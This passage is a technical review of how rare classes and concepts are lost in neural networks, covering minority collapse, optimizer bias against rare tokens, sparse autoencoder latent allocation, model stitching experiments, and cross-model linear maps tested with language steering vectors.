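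With seven majority classes, ResNet18 merged the minority classes completely at $R = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10 and $R = 3{,}000$ on FashionMNIST, ratios that left one or two training pictures per minority class. To check whether the network had simply seen too few examples, Fang and colleagues held the minority classes at five or six pictures each and compared $R = 1$ with $R = 1{,}000$. Accuracy on the minority classes was worse at the higher ratio, even though the only change was to add majority pictures, so imbalance does harm beyond that of scarcity.

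Overall accuracy shows little of this harm. At $R = 1{,}000$ on FashionMNIST, with seven majority classes, VGG11 correctly classified 17% of minority-class test pictures and 69% of all test pictures. The test set has equal numbers of every class, so accuracy on the majority classes must have been about 91%. If the test set had followed the training frequencies, 0.04% of its pictures would have come from the minority classes, and overall accuracy would also have been about 91%.

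Minority Collapse merges rare classes with one another, not with the common ones. In Hong and Ling's model, the minority predictions remain distinct from the majority ones just past the threshold, and that difference disappears only under a stronger penalty. In the example of the dangerous requests, the distinction between two rare kinds of danger, such as questions about poisons and questions about explosives, would be most at risk, while the broader distinction between dangerous and ordinary requests would last longer. In practice, rare classes can merge with one another and also be confused with common ones. Fang and colleagues found that their networks also mistook many minority pictures for majority ones.

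### From classifier vectors to representations

Fang and colleagues' theorem and angle measurements concern the last layer's classifier vectors. If two of those vectors merge, the layers below may still represent the two classes differently, and a new probe could separate them. A map that reads an earlier layer might not be affected.

Later theory extends the result to the final representations. In Hong and Ling's model, the minority classes' average representations merge along with the predictions. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) assumes that activations cannot be negative, as in many real networks, and derives a separate threshold for each class. A class with fewer training examples than its threshold becomes indistinguishable from others.

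Contrastive learning trains representations directly, without classifier vectors, by pulling similar examples together and pushing different ones apart. Even so, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that the representations of all minority classes merge into a single vector once the imbalance passes a finite threshold. Their proof covers one majority class and any number of equally rare minority classes. All these results treat the representations as free variables, so they describe which representations minimise the loss rather than which ones a particular network will learn.

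Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, confirmed that averaging over examples is responsible. They instead averaged the loss within each class, then over classes. At the minimum of this loss, all classes are evenly spaced, however unequal their sizes, as long as each has at least one example.

Even spacing in training does not guarantee good recognition, though. Repeating each minority example $R$ times has the same effect on the loss as averaging by class. Fang and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST with seven majority classes, and $R = 1{,}000$ raised VGG11's accuracy on the minority classes from 17% to 30.5%. But the best test results never came from 1,000 repetitions. With six pictures per class, a network can separate the training examples perfectly and still not recognize new ones.

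### Rare tokens in language models

A language model is also a kind of classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary in which some tokens are far more common than others. However, the theory assumes neural collapse, which would give all contexts that precede the same token the same representation, and this assumption fails for language models. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the representations of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts that precede the same token.

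Abrahao argues that models need this variance. If the choice between two tokens of the same category depends on context, the representations have to vary with context, and vary more when the context provides more information. Abrahao proved this for categories of two tokens. The theorems about merging classes therefore do not carry over directly to language models. But the measurements included only tokens that appeared at least 50 times in the test text, so they do not show that distinctions between the rarest tokens survive.

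There is some evidence that the vectors of unused tokens do merge. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examines the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models use both to read tokens and to predict them. In the smallest of four models, the average cosine between the vectors of unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for used ones. In the largest it was 0.24, compared with 0.01, so the effect is weaker in larger models but still present. The merging also made the tokens harder to use later. Training runs that used ordinary words and letters as symbols reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, while runs with unseen tokens took about 5,000. Li and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that the classifier vectors of classes with no training examples all coincide.

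The optimizer, which is the rule for updating the weights, can also make a model underestimate the probability of rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses Adam and similar methods, which divide each correction to a weight by a running average of the size of recent corrections. When a rare token appears, the correction to raise its probability is large, and it immediately inflates the running average, which shrinks the upward step. While the token is absent, the average decays, so the many small downward steps become relatively larger. The probability therefore settles below the token's true frequency, and lowering the learning rate does not help.

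For tokens that appear at regular intervals, Kar derived the ratio of the learned probability to the true frequency:

$$\frac{p^*}{q} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

Here $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens in each training batch, and $\beta_2$ controls how slowly the running average changes. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that appears about once in 800,000 tokens gets only 3% of the probability it should. This would raise the average loss by a few millionths of a bit. In Kar's simulations, the bias was even larger when rare tokens arrived at random, and plain gradient descent showed almost none. Large batches make the problem much smaller. With a million tokens per batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million.

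Rare distinctions also take longer to learn, so a run that stops early may not learn them at all. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) split a table of which words follow which contexts into independent patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In a simplified model of training, the strongest patterns are learned fastest. For a classifier with majority and minority classes, the singular value is $\sqrt{n_A}$ for distinctions among majority classes, $\sqrt{n_B}$ for distinctions among minority classes, and between these values for the distinction between the two groups. Training therefore learns the differences among rare classes last, and Hong and Ling's penalty removes these same differences first.

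### How a sparse autoencoder allocates its latents

A sparse autoencoder has no classes to merge, but it has a limited number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat its training as a problem of allocation. They assume that activations are sums of features, each present in only a small fraction of cases, and that each latent serves a single feature. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents, the autoencoder should choose

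$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\; \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case every feature is either present or absent and has the same size. One latent is then enough to reproduce a feature, and further latents add nothing. Giving feature $i$ its latent reduces the average loss in proportion to $p_i$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features and ignore the rest. (If features differed in size, a large rare one could come before a small common one.)

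Suppose that $p_i$ falls as $i^{-1.5}$, so that the hundredth most common feature is a thousand times rarer than the most common. The share of feature occurrences that $N$ latents miss is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i>N} i^{-1.5}}{\sum_{i\ge 1} i^{-1.5}} \;\approx\; \frac{2/\sqrt{N}}{2.612}$$

With 10,000 latents, the autoencoder misses 0.77% of feature occurrences, including every occurrence of every feature rarer than the ten-thousandth. Increasing the number of latents to a million raises coverage from about 99.2% to 99.92%, a small change in the average that adds 990,000 features.

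The average hides less if frequencies fall more slowly. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern in language, the $i$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With a million features, the top 10,000 would account for only 68% of occurrences, and errors on the remaining 32% would be hard to miss in the average loss.

### When common features absorb the latents

Some features have more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but a sparse autoencoder can reduce its loss further by placing many latents around it, each active on a short arc. In experiments with artificial data, Michaud and colleagues found that adding latents to a circle could keep reducing the loss until there were dozens of them.

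If the loss on such a feature falls slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$, extra latents for it can be worth more than a first latent for a rare feature. Let frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the proportion of latents that find a new feature tends to zero. These formulas assume that every feature has the same kind of loss curve.

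A single common feature can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million latents, in which only the most common feature had many dimensions and $\alpha$ was 0.5. It found just 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to that one feature. Latents go to the common feature until one more would reduce the loss no more than a first latent for the next rare feature. With $\beta = 0.05$, this balance point comes at roughly 3 million features.

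Michaud and colleagues doubt that real autoencoders behave this way. The slow improvement appeared when all the points of a feature lay at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it does if a feature can vary in strength, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider the second case more realistic. In autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2, they also found few of the near-duplicate latents that heavy crowding would produce. An autoencoder for an image network had more, but those could be simple copies.

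Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They sorted the latents of two Gemma autoencoders by how often each was active, found that the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative. The autoencoders would then be further from the crowding regime, and rare features would account for much more of the total than in the 99.2% example. As Michaud and colleagues point out, the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the underlying features, so neither estimate of $\alpha$ is secure.

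### Concept frequency and dictionary size

The best direct evidence that autoencoders learn concepts in order of frequency comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. All three dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

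Even in the largest, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100–200 concepts in each group. They gave the model a prompt about each concept and took the five most active latents. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically described the concept.

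Concepts that were common in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. Concepts reached an even chance of having a latent at a similar frequency in all four groups, consistently a little below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

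This fits the allocation model, but with frequency falling more slowly than in the worked example. If an autoencoder learns features in strict order of frequency, its threshold is the frequency of the $N$th feature. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ therefore points to Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues also suggest, with an exponent of 1 rather than the example's 1.5. With only three dictionaries, the evidence for the exact exponent is weak.

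By this standard, one dangerous request in a thousand is not especially rare. If requests were 100 tokens long and each dangerous one mentioned the relevant concept once, the concept would appear once in 100,000 tokens, about 120 times more often than the threshold for the largest dictionary. This assumes that the dictionary's training text resembled the requests. The concept could be far rarer in general web text, which is one reason to train autoencoders on text from a specialized domain.

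The dictionaries' training text was similar to the model's own, so it is unclear from the experiment whether a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text or in the model's text mattered. A missing latent also does not always mean that a distinction has collapsed, because several broader latents may together preserve the concept in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

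### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an autoencoder has not learned a feature, and no combination of other latents makes up for it, the feature ends up in the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and reconstructed activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error in autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activations predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. Another linear function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared size.

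The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features that larger dictionaries learn. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers for a fixed number of active latents. It also seemed to be a different kind of error, since an autoencoder trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret. Both parts made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. A larger dictionary may therefore recover rarer concepts without ever reproducing the activations completely.

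Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small autoencoder can indicate in advance where a large one will do badly. But these measurements came from 300 passages of general text, which may not have contained the rarest concepts.

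## Can a stitched network score well without carrying the distinction?

A stitched network can score well even when its source lacks information that the receiver normally uses. A high score shows only that the receiver got enough information to answer the test questions. Many researchers have inferred from a low stitching penalty that the two networks encode similar information, which would suggest that the source encodes the distinctions the receiver relies on, perhaps including rare ones. Experiments on image classifiers show that this inference can fail badly.

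*KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to build networks that trade accuracy against speed, makes the narrower, safer claim that a high score implies the source contains enough information for the task. None of the experiments below contradicts this claim, but it covers only the distinctions that affect the answers.

### The case for the inference

Bansal and colleagues contrasted two extreme views of training. In one, each network solves a task in its own way, so its layers are useless to any other network. In the other, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them.

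Their results favoured shared representations. They joined networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, all on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the joined networks' error rates were at most about 5 percentage points higher. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures even improved a network trained on 10,000.

Stitching also has an advantage over measures that compare the geometry of two representations. If 1,000 random numbers are appended to a representation, a geometric measure will show a large change, although nothing useful has changed, while a stitching layer can discard the extra numbers. But as Bansal and colleagues acknowledged, this makes the result depend on the task. A stitching layer trained on a task that does not need a distinction can discard that distinction in the same way.

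When the task needs a distinction, stitching can reveal its loss. Bansal and colleagues trained a source only to tell objects from animals, then stitched it into a receiver that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The receiver performed about as well with the first half of the source's layers as with its own, but worse with later layers. The early layers had kept differences that the two labels did not require, and the later ones had lost some of them. All ten classes were equally common, so this loss was easy to see in the average.

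### Late layers in place of early ones

Doubts arose when researchers joined layers at different depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair, connecting each block of layers in the source to each block in the receiver. A source's late layers could replace almost any earlier part of the receiver with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had expected each layer to match only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours, since networks supposedly discard detail as they process a picture.

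Hernandez and colleagues considered several explanations. Late layers might keep more detail than people had assumed. They might instead keep little more than the picture's class, which would be all the stitching layer needed to pass on. Or the stitching layer might "hack" the receiver by producing unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answers. To check for hacking, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, but the results were inconclusive.

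### Colour in place of shape

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the inference on networks they had trained to use different information. They started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, so that either colour or shape was enough to identify it. They also made versions of the data that forced a network to learn one or the other. One had random colours and labels that depended on the digit, another had random digits and labels that depended on the colour, and a third had plain patches of colour with no digits.

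The receiver was the network trained to recognize digits by shape. Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on the pictures in which colour and digit agreed. The receiver alone classified 97.8% of these correctly. When the early layers came from a network trained on colour, accuracy rose to 99.9%, a result usually taken to mean that the two networks encode similar information.

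They also swapped the two networks' roles. The network trained on plain colour patches scored 68.6% on the same pictures, and 98.5% with early layers from the shape network. Each network's representation therefore appeared better than the other's, which casts doubt on using the stitching penalty to rank representations.

A defender of stitching could object that these pictures did contain digits, so the colour network's early layers might have passed on information about shape even though the network never learned to use it. The objects-and-animals experiment makes this plausible, since early layers there kept differences that the labels did not require.

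Smith and colleagues therefore removed shape from the data. They took a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, which scored 99.0% on its own task, and joined it to a source trained on plain colour patches. They trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches, with each colour standing for one of the ten classes. The joined network scored 100% wherever they joined the two. The patches contained no digits, so the source could not have passed on any information about digits.

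This experiment departs from the usual procedure, which trains and tests the stitching layer on the receiver's own task. Smith and colleagues explain that they had to change the task to rule out leakage. The change makes the two scores harder to compare, because naming a plain colour is much easier than reading handwriting.

An untrained source also reached 100% on the colour patches. Plain colours are so easy to separate that even random early layers preserve the differences between them. The check that Bansal and colleagues ran with random weights would have caught this. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the colour network had learned, but it does show that a simple stitching layer and a frozen receiver can turn well-separated categories into correct answers, whatever separates them.

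### How a stitch can pass on a class code

The reason is largely a matter of geometry. Suppose that the source's activations for $K$ classes form tight clusters around the points $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_K$. For each class $k$, choose any activation $t_k$ that the receiver would assign to that class. An affine stitching layer with matrix $M$ and offset $b$ then needs to satisfy

$$M\mu_k + b = t_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \ldots, K$$

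These equations have a solution if no centre is a weighted average of the others, where the weights may be negative. Random centres almost always meet this condition if the representation has at least $K-1$ numbers. The last layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, receives 2,048 numbers, more than the 999 needed for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The equations don't depend on why an example landed near $\mu_k$. Whether the source used colour or shape, the stitching layer will pass on the class without the evidence behind it. The pairing of classes is also arbitrary. Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in two and rejoined it with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. When they rejoined it in the later layers, the network did this about as accurately as it had originally recognized digits.

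At earlier joints, the stitching layer has to apply the same matrix at every position in the picture, so it has less freedom than the equations imply. But its output only has to lead the receiver to the right answer, not match an exact target.

In the clearest demonstration, Smith and colleagues used random points in place of a source network. They chose one point for each class, generated thousands of noisy copies of it, and fed these to the stitching layer as if they were a source's activations. The shape-trained digit receiver classified them at least as accurately as it classified real pictures. When they increased the noise so that the clusters spread out, a similar receiver's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, as expected if accuracy depends on the separation between clusters.

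They then tried larger networks and less similar tasks. In the birdsong experiment, for example, the stitched network had to assign each of ten kinds of photograph to one of ten bird species. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The last column below gives the accuracy that a stitched network had to match. This was usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task, but the Stylized receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was higher, so that was used instead.

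| Source | Receiver trained on | Joined at the earliest point | Joined before the last layer | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on colour patches | Greyscale digits | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Random clusters, 1,000 classes | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, 10 classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
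| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Not every pair of networks can be stitched, as the last row shows. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Stylized network separates its categories less well, since it is less accurate to begin with. Most of the other pairs work only at later joints, where networks tend to cluster their activations by class. Each of the larger experiments was run only once, and Smith and colleagues treat them as supporting evidence for the controlled ones.

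The same thing can happen with networks that generate pictures. In an autoencoder, the encoder compresses a picture into a short code and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Smith and colleagues used a stitching layer to join an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. They trained the layer to map each item of clothing to a paired digit. The output looked like handwritten digits, although they judged this only by eye. A decoder trained on digits tends to draw digits, so convincing output is weak evidence that much information about the input survived.

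A stitch could lose the dangerous requests in this way if the receiver sorted requests by topic and the source's activations formed one tight cluster per topic.

### Equal losses and different information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tried to state exactly what a successful stitch proves. Let $Z_1$ be the source's representation, $Z_2$ the receiver's, and $Y$ the correct answer. They assume that the receiver makes the best possible use of $Z_2$ and that the stitching layer can be any function. They then argue that the source can replace the receiver's early layers with no change in log loss if and only if

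$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0$$

This means that the receiver's representation contains no information about the answer that is missing from the source's. The source may still contain information that the receiver lacks, so Almudévar and Ortega would require successful stitches in both directions to show that two networks contain the same information about the answer. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, they often found that one direction worked much better than the other.

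But even their one-way claim is too strong. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, each representation is a single guess that is right 90% of the time, and the two networks make their mistakes independently. Replacing the receiver's guess with the source's leaves the log loss at 0.47 bits, yet someone who saw both guesses could reduce it to 0.26 bits. The receiver's guess therefore contains 0.21 bits of information about the answer that the source's lacks. Unless the loss is zero, in which case neither network has anything to add, equal losses show only that the two do equally well on average.

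Almudévar and Ortega's comparison of fine and coarse labels is better supported. If two representations contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any broader label that it determines, but the reverse does not hold. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. With rare exceptions, pairs of networks scored at least as high on the broad classes as on the detailed ones.

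### Layers that match other layers better than themselves

Balogh and Jelasity tested task-loss matching on the premise that every layer in a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network. They trained ten copies each of two image networks on CIFAR-10, joined every layer to every other, and noted which joint gave the highest accuracy. Task-loss matching identified the correct layer only 63.75% of the time in ResNet-18, which has eight layers to choose from, and 24.17% of the time in ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer with twelve. Direct matching was correct 100% of the time in both.

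The failure may be partly due to noise. If many joints give almost the same high accuracy, small random differences determine which ranks first. But that is still a problem, because a measure that scores nearly all layers as equally similar cannot show what any one of them has lost.

Noise also cannot explain why the activations changed. Balogh and Jelasity started task-loss matching from the solution that direct matching had found. When they joined a layer to itself, the stitching layer therefore began as a perfect copy, and training could only make the copy less exact. They then trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from those it produces for unrelated pictures. In most cases the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones, even though the joined network remained very accurate.

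This supports the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. It also makes average accuracy a poor guide to rare cases. The receiver's later layers are processing activations unlike any in training, so correct answers on common inputs are little evidence of how those layers will process a rare one.

Balogh and Jelasity think that task-loss matching can still show that two networks are *not* similar, but a stitch can fail for other reasons. Mai and colleagues joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, at the second layer and tested them on satellite photographs. Task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy from a random start, and 51.7% when they first trained the stitching layer to match the receiver's final activations. The source therefore contained the information, but training from a random start had failed to find a way to use it.

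*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) describes a control that supports the same conclusion, using networks that classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions). Networks stitched to themselves kept between 29% and 99% of their original performance, depending on the depth at which they were joined. A low score between two different networks would therefore not prove that the source network had lost anything.

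### Why direct matching is only a partial remedy

Direct matching avoids activations outside the receiver's usual range because it trains the stitching layer to reproduce normal ones. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, whenever direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations were also within that range. But it identified the corresponding layer every time only within a single network. Between separately trained networks, it did so 66.39% of the time for ResNet-18 and 11.85% for ViT-Ti, compared with 35.28% and 10.00% for task-loss matching.

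Direct matching also doesn't reliably distinguish networks that rely on different evidence. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) added to each CIFAR-10 photograph a small patch of pixels whose colour revealed the class. A network trained on these pictures came to depend on the patch and did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched this network into a normal receiver, using pictures that contained both the patch and the objects. In the deep layers, the two networks scored as highly similar under direct matching and every other training objective they tried.

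Neural collapse is a likely explanation. If the receiver's deep activations for each class gather around a single point, a source that passes on only the class can reproduce them almost exactly.

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source's representation of it almost exactly matches that of the picture. They then train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs, with the receiver's responses to them as the target, and test it on real pictures. If the receiver relies on something that the source does not represent, it will respond quite differently to an artificial input than to the original picture, and the stitching layer will learn the wrong correspondence. Under this test, the similarity between the pixel-based source and the normal receiver quickly fell to chance in the deeper layers.

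The test reveals inputs that the source merges and the receiver separates, which is close to what is needed to detect collapse. But like direct matching, it averages over the training pictures, so a rare category still has little effect on the result.

Suppose the receiver places a one-in-a-thousand category a distance of 3 from the common one, and the source does not separate them at all. Direct matching with squared error can do no better than send both to their overall mean. The average error is then only 0.009, the same as the variance along the rare direction in the earlier ridge example, but the error on each rare case is about 9.

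### Rarity in the stitching experiments

None of these experiments varies how rare a category is. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, and Smith and colleagues generated the same number of noisy examples for every class. They also reduced the number of classes, and found that a receiver with 1,000 classes could learn to classify just two clusters of noise perfectly within a single pass through the data. Reducing the number of classes does not change how often each one appears, however. The evidence that stitching can miss a *rare* distinction is therefore indirect, and comes from combining these results with the arithmetic of averages.

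Mai and colleagues had data that could have provided one. Their satellite photographs and pictures of moths and butterflies came from collections in which some categories are far more common than others. They took equal numbers from each category so that imbalance would not complicate their comparison of stitching methods. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the rare categories from the experiment.

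Their results show that an average can conceal many new errors even when the data are balanced. On the satellite photographs, they compared DINOv2 using SigLIP2's early layers with DINOv2 using its own, and added the same extra layer to both versions to make the comparison fair. SigLIP2's early layers raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.2%, a negative stitching penalty. Yet of the 1,612 test pictures, the stitched network got 126 wrong that DINOv2 with its own early layers had got right, and got 163 right that DINOv2 had got wrong. Each of the 62 categories had 26 test pictures, so the overall accuracy would have been the same whether the 126 new errors were spread across all the categories or concentrated in five.

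## Do rare concepts survive maps between language models?

Some rare concepts do not survive. In the best-documented case, researchers joined two language models with a linear map that had a modest average loss. Steering vectors that make a model write in German kept nearly all their effect when transferred through the map, but the one for Latvian had no effect. This is closer to a test of rarity than the stitching experiments, because languages differ enormously in frequency and the classes in those experiments did not. But some of the failures likely have causes other than rarity.

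### Maps between a small model and a large one

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between the residual streams of different-sized models from the same family. A residual stream is the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output. For languages, they used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

One affine map, $T_\uparrow$, turns the small model's activations $h_S$ into the large model's $h_L$, and another, $T_\downarrow$, goes the other way. The researchers trained both at once to minimize

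$$\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow h_S,\, h_L) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow h_L,\, h_S) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_S,\, h_S) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_L,\, h_L)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms are ordinary direct matching. The last two are an inversion penalty, which is large if going through one map and back through the other does not return to the starting point. After trying several values, they set its strength $\alpha$ to 1.

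A map that merges two categories can't be undone, so merging them increases the inversion penalty. But this penalty is averaged over tokens, like the first two terms, so a rare category has just as little weight in it.

The training data came from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. The researchers used 180,000 samples, cut to 128 tokens each for the Gemma models, and tested the maps on another 1,000. When they fed 9B's activations through the map into the later layers of 2B, the average loss in predicting the next token was 2.73, which is 8.3% higher than the 2.52 for 2B on its own.

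Mapping in the other direction, from 2B into 9B, worked less well. The loss was 3.28, 39% above 9B's own and well above even 2B's. But mapping 2B's activations into 9B and back again gave a loss within 1% of 2B's own. The mapped activations therefore still contained nearly all the information 2B needed to predict text, but 9B's later layers could not use it well.

These losses are averages over web pages, with no separate figures for each language. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is Latvian and that the map adds 5 to the loss on every Latvian token. The average would rise by only 0.00005, too little to notice beside the 0.21 that the map into 2B added overall.

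### Twenty languages

To test individual concepts, Chen and colleagues made steering vectors for 20 languages from Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the same text in that language, and scaled the result to length 1. Steering with this vector $v$ changes each activation $h$ to

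$$h' = h + (\bar z - v^\top h)\,v$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $v^\top h$ on text in the target language. Every activation then has the value along $v$ that is typical of that language.

To transfer a vector, they multiplied it by the map's matrix, scaled it back to length 1, and measured $\bar z$ again in the receiving model. They then gave the model 163 prompts that did not ask for a specific language and used software to identify the language of each response. The table shows how often the responses were in the intended language. A native vector is one computed in the model it steers.

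| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 67% | 64% | 9% | 53% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, native vectors in 2B succeeded 54% of the time and transferred ones 29%. The transferred rate is about half the native rate, but very few individual languages kept close to half of the native effect. Six (German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) kept more than 80%, and eight kept less than 10%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the distribution had two peaks, one near complete success and one near complete failure.

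These differences are too large to be due to chance. For Hungarian in 2B, the 95% confidence interval was 65–79% with the native vector and 3–10% with the transferred one.

### Did rarity cause the failures?

Chen and colleagues estimated how common each language was by identifying the language of sentences in 100,000 samples of OpenWebText. Steering vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

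However, the common languages are also mostly close relatives of English or of each other, which might make them easier to map. Comparing languages within a family helps separate the two explanations. Among the Romance languages, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese kept 83–93% of the native effect in 2B. Romanian, which is much less common online, kept less than a quarter, which favours frequency over relatedness as an explanation.

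Rarity alone cannot explain the result for Greek, which kept 56% of its native effect when mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model but only 5% in the other direction. Both maps were trained on the same text, so Greek was equally rare for both.

The Hungarian and Latvian failures in 2B look the most striking, but they are weak evidence that the map lost something, because the vectors hardly worked in 9B, the model they came from. A vector that fails in its own model may still point in a useful direction, as the French one did, with 9% success in 9B and 77% after transfer to 2B. But it is unclear whether the Hungarian and Latvian vectors contained anything useful to transfer.

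The weak results in 9B suggest a fault in the experiment rather than a property of the languages, because they fall in an unbroken alphabetical run. When the languages are sorted alphabetically by two-letter code, the nine from French to Romanian all have native success rates of 9% or less, and the other eleven all have at least 17%.

These results also distort the measure of transfer, which is the transferred vector's success rate divided by the native vector's, capped at 1. In 9B, Romanian counts as a complete success because its native vector never worked and the transferred one worked 1% of the time. Latvian counts as a complete failure because neither vector ever worked.

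Czech is better evidence that the maps lost something, because its native vectors worked in both models but its transferred vectors failed in both. Bulgarian, Estonian, Slovak and Slovenian show the same pattern.

### How a map can lose a rare language without a penalty

In the earlier ridge example, a penalty on large weights shrank the rare direction. Chen and colleagues describe no such penalty, but rarity can still matter if the relation between the two models differs across languages, because a single affine map must then trade accuracy on some languages for accuracy on others.

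Consider one direction in the source, uncorrelated with the others. Suppose that common text varies along it with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the weight $m_{\text{com}}$ would translate this variation correctly. Text in a rare language, with frequency $p$, lies a distance $\delta$ further along, and translating that difference correctly would take a different weight, $m_{\text{rare}}$. Least squares chooses

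$$m = \frac{\sigma^2 m_{\text{com}} + p(1-p)\,\delta^2\, m_{\text{rare}}}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

which is an average of the two weights, with each counted in proportion to the variance it explains. Let $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\delta = 3$, $m_{\text{com}} = 0.1$ and $m_{\text{rare}} = 1$. If the two languages are equally common, the map keeps 72% of the difference between them. If one makes up a thousandth of the text, the map keeps 11%, however much text there is.

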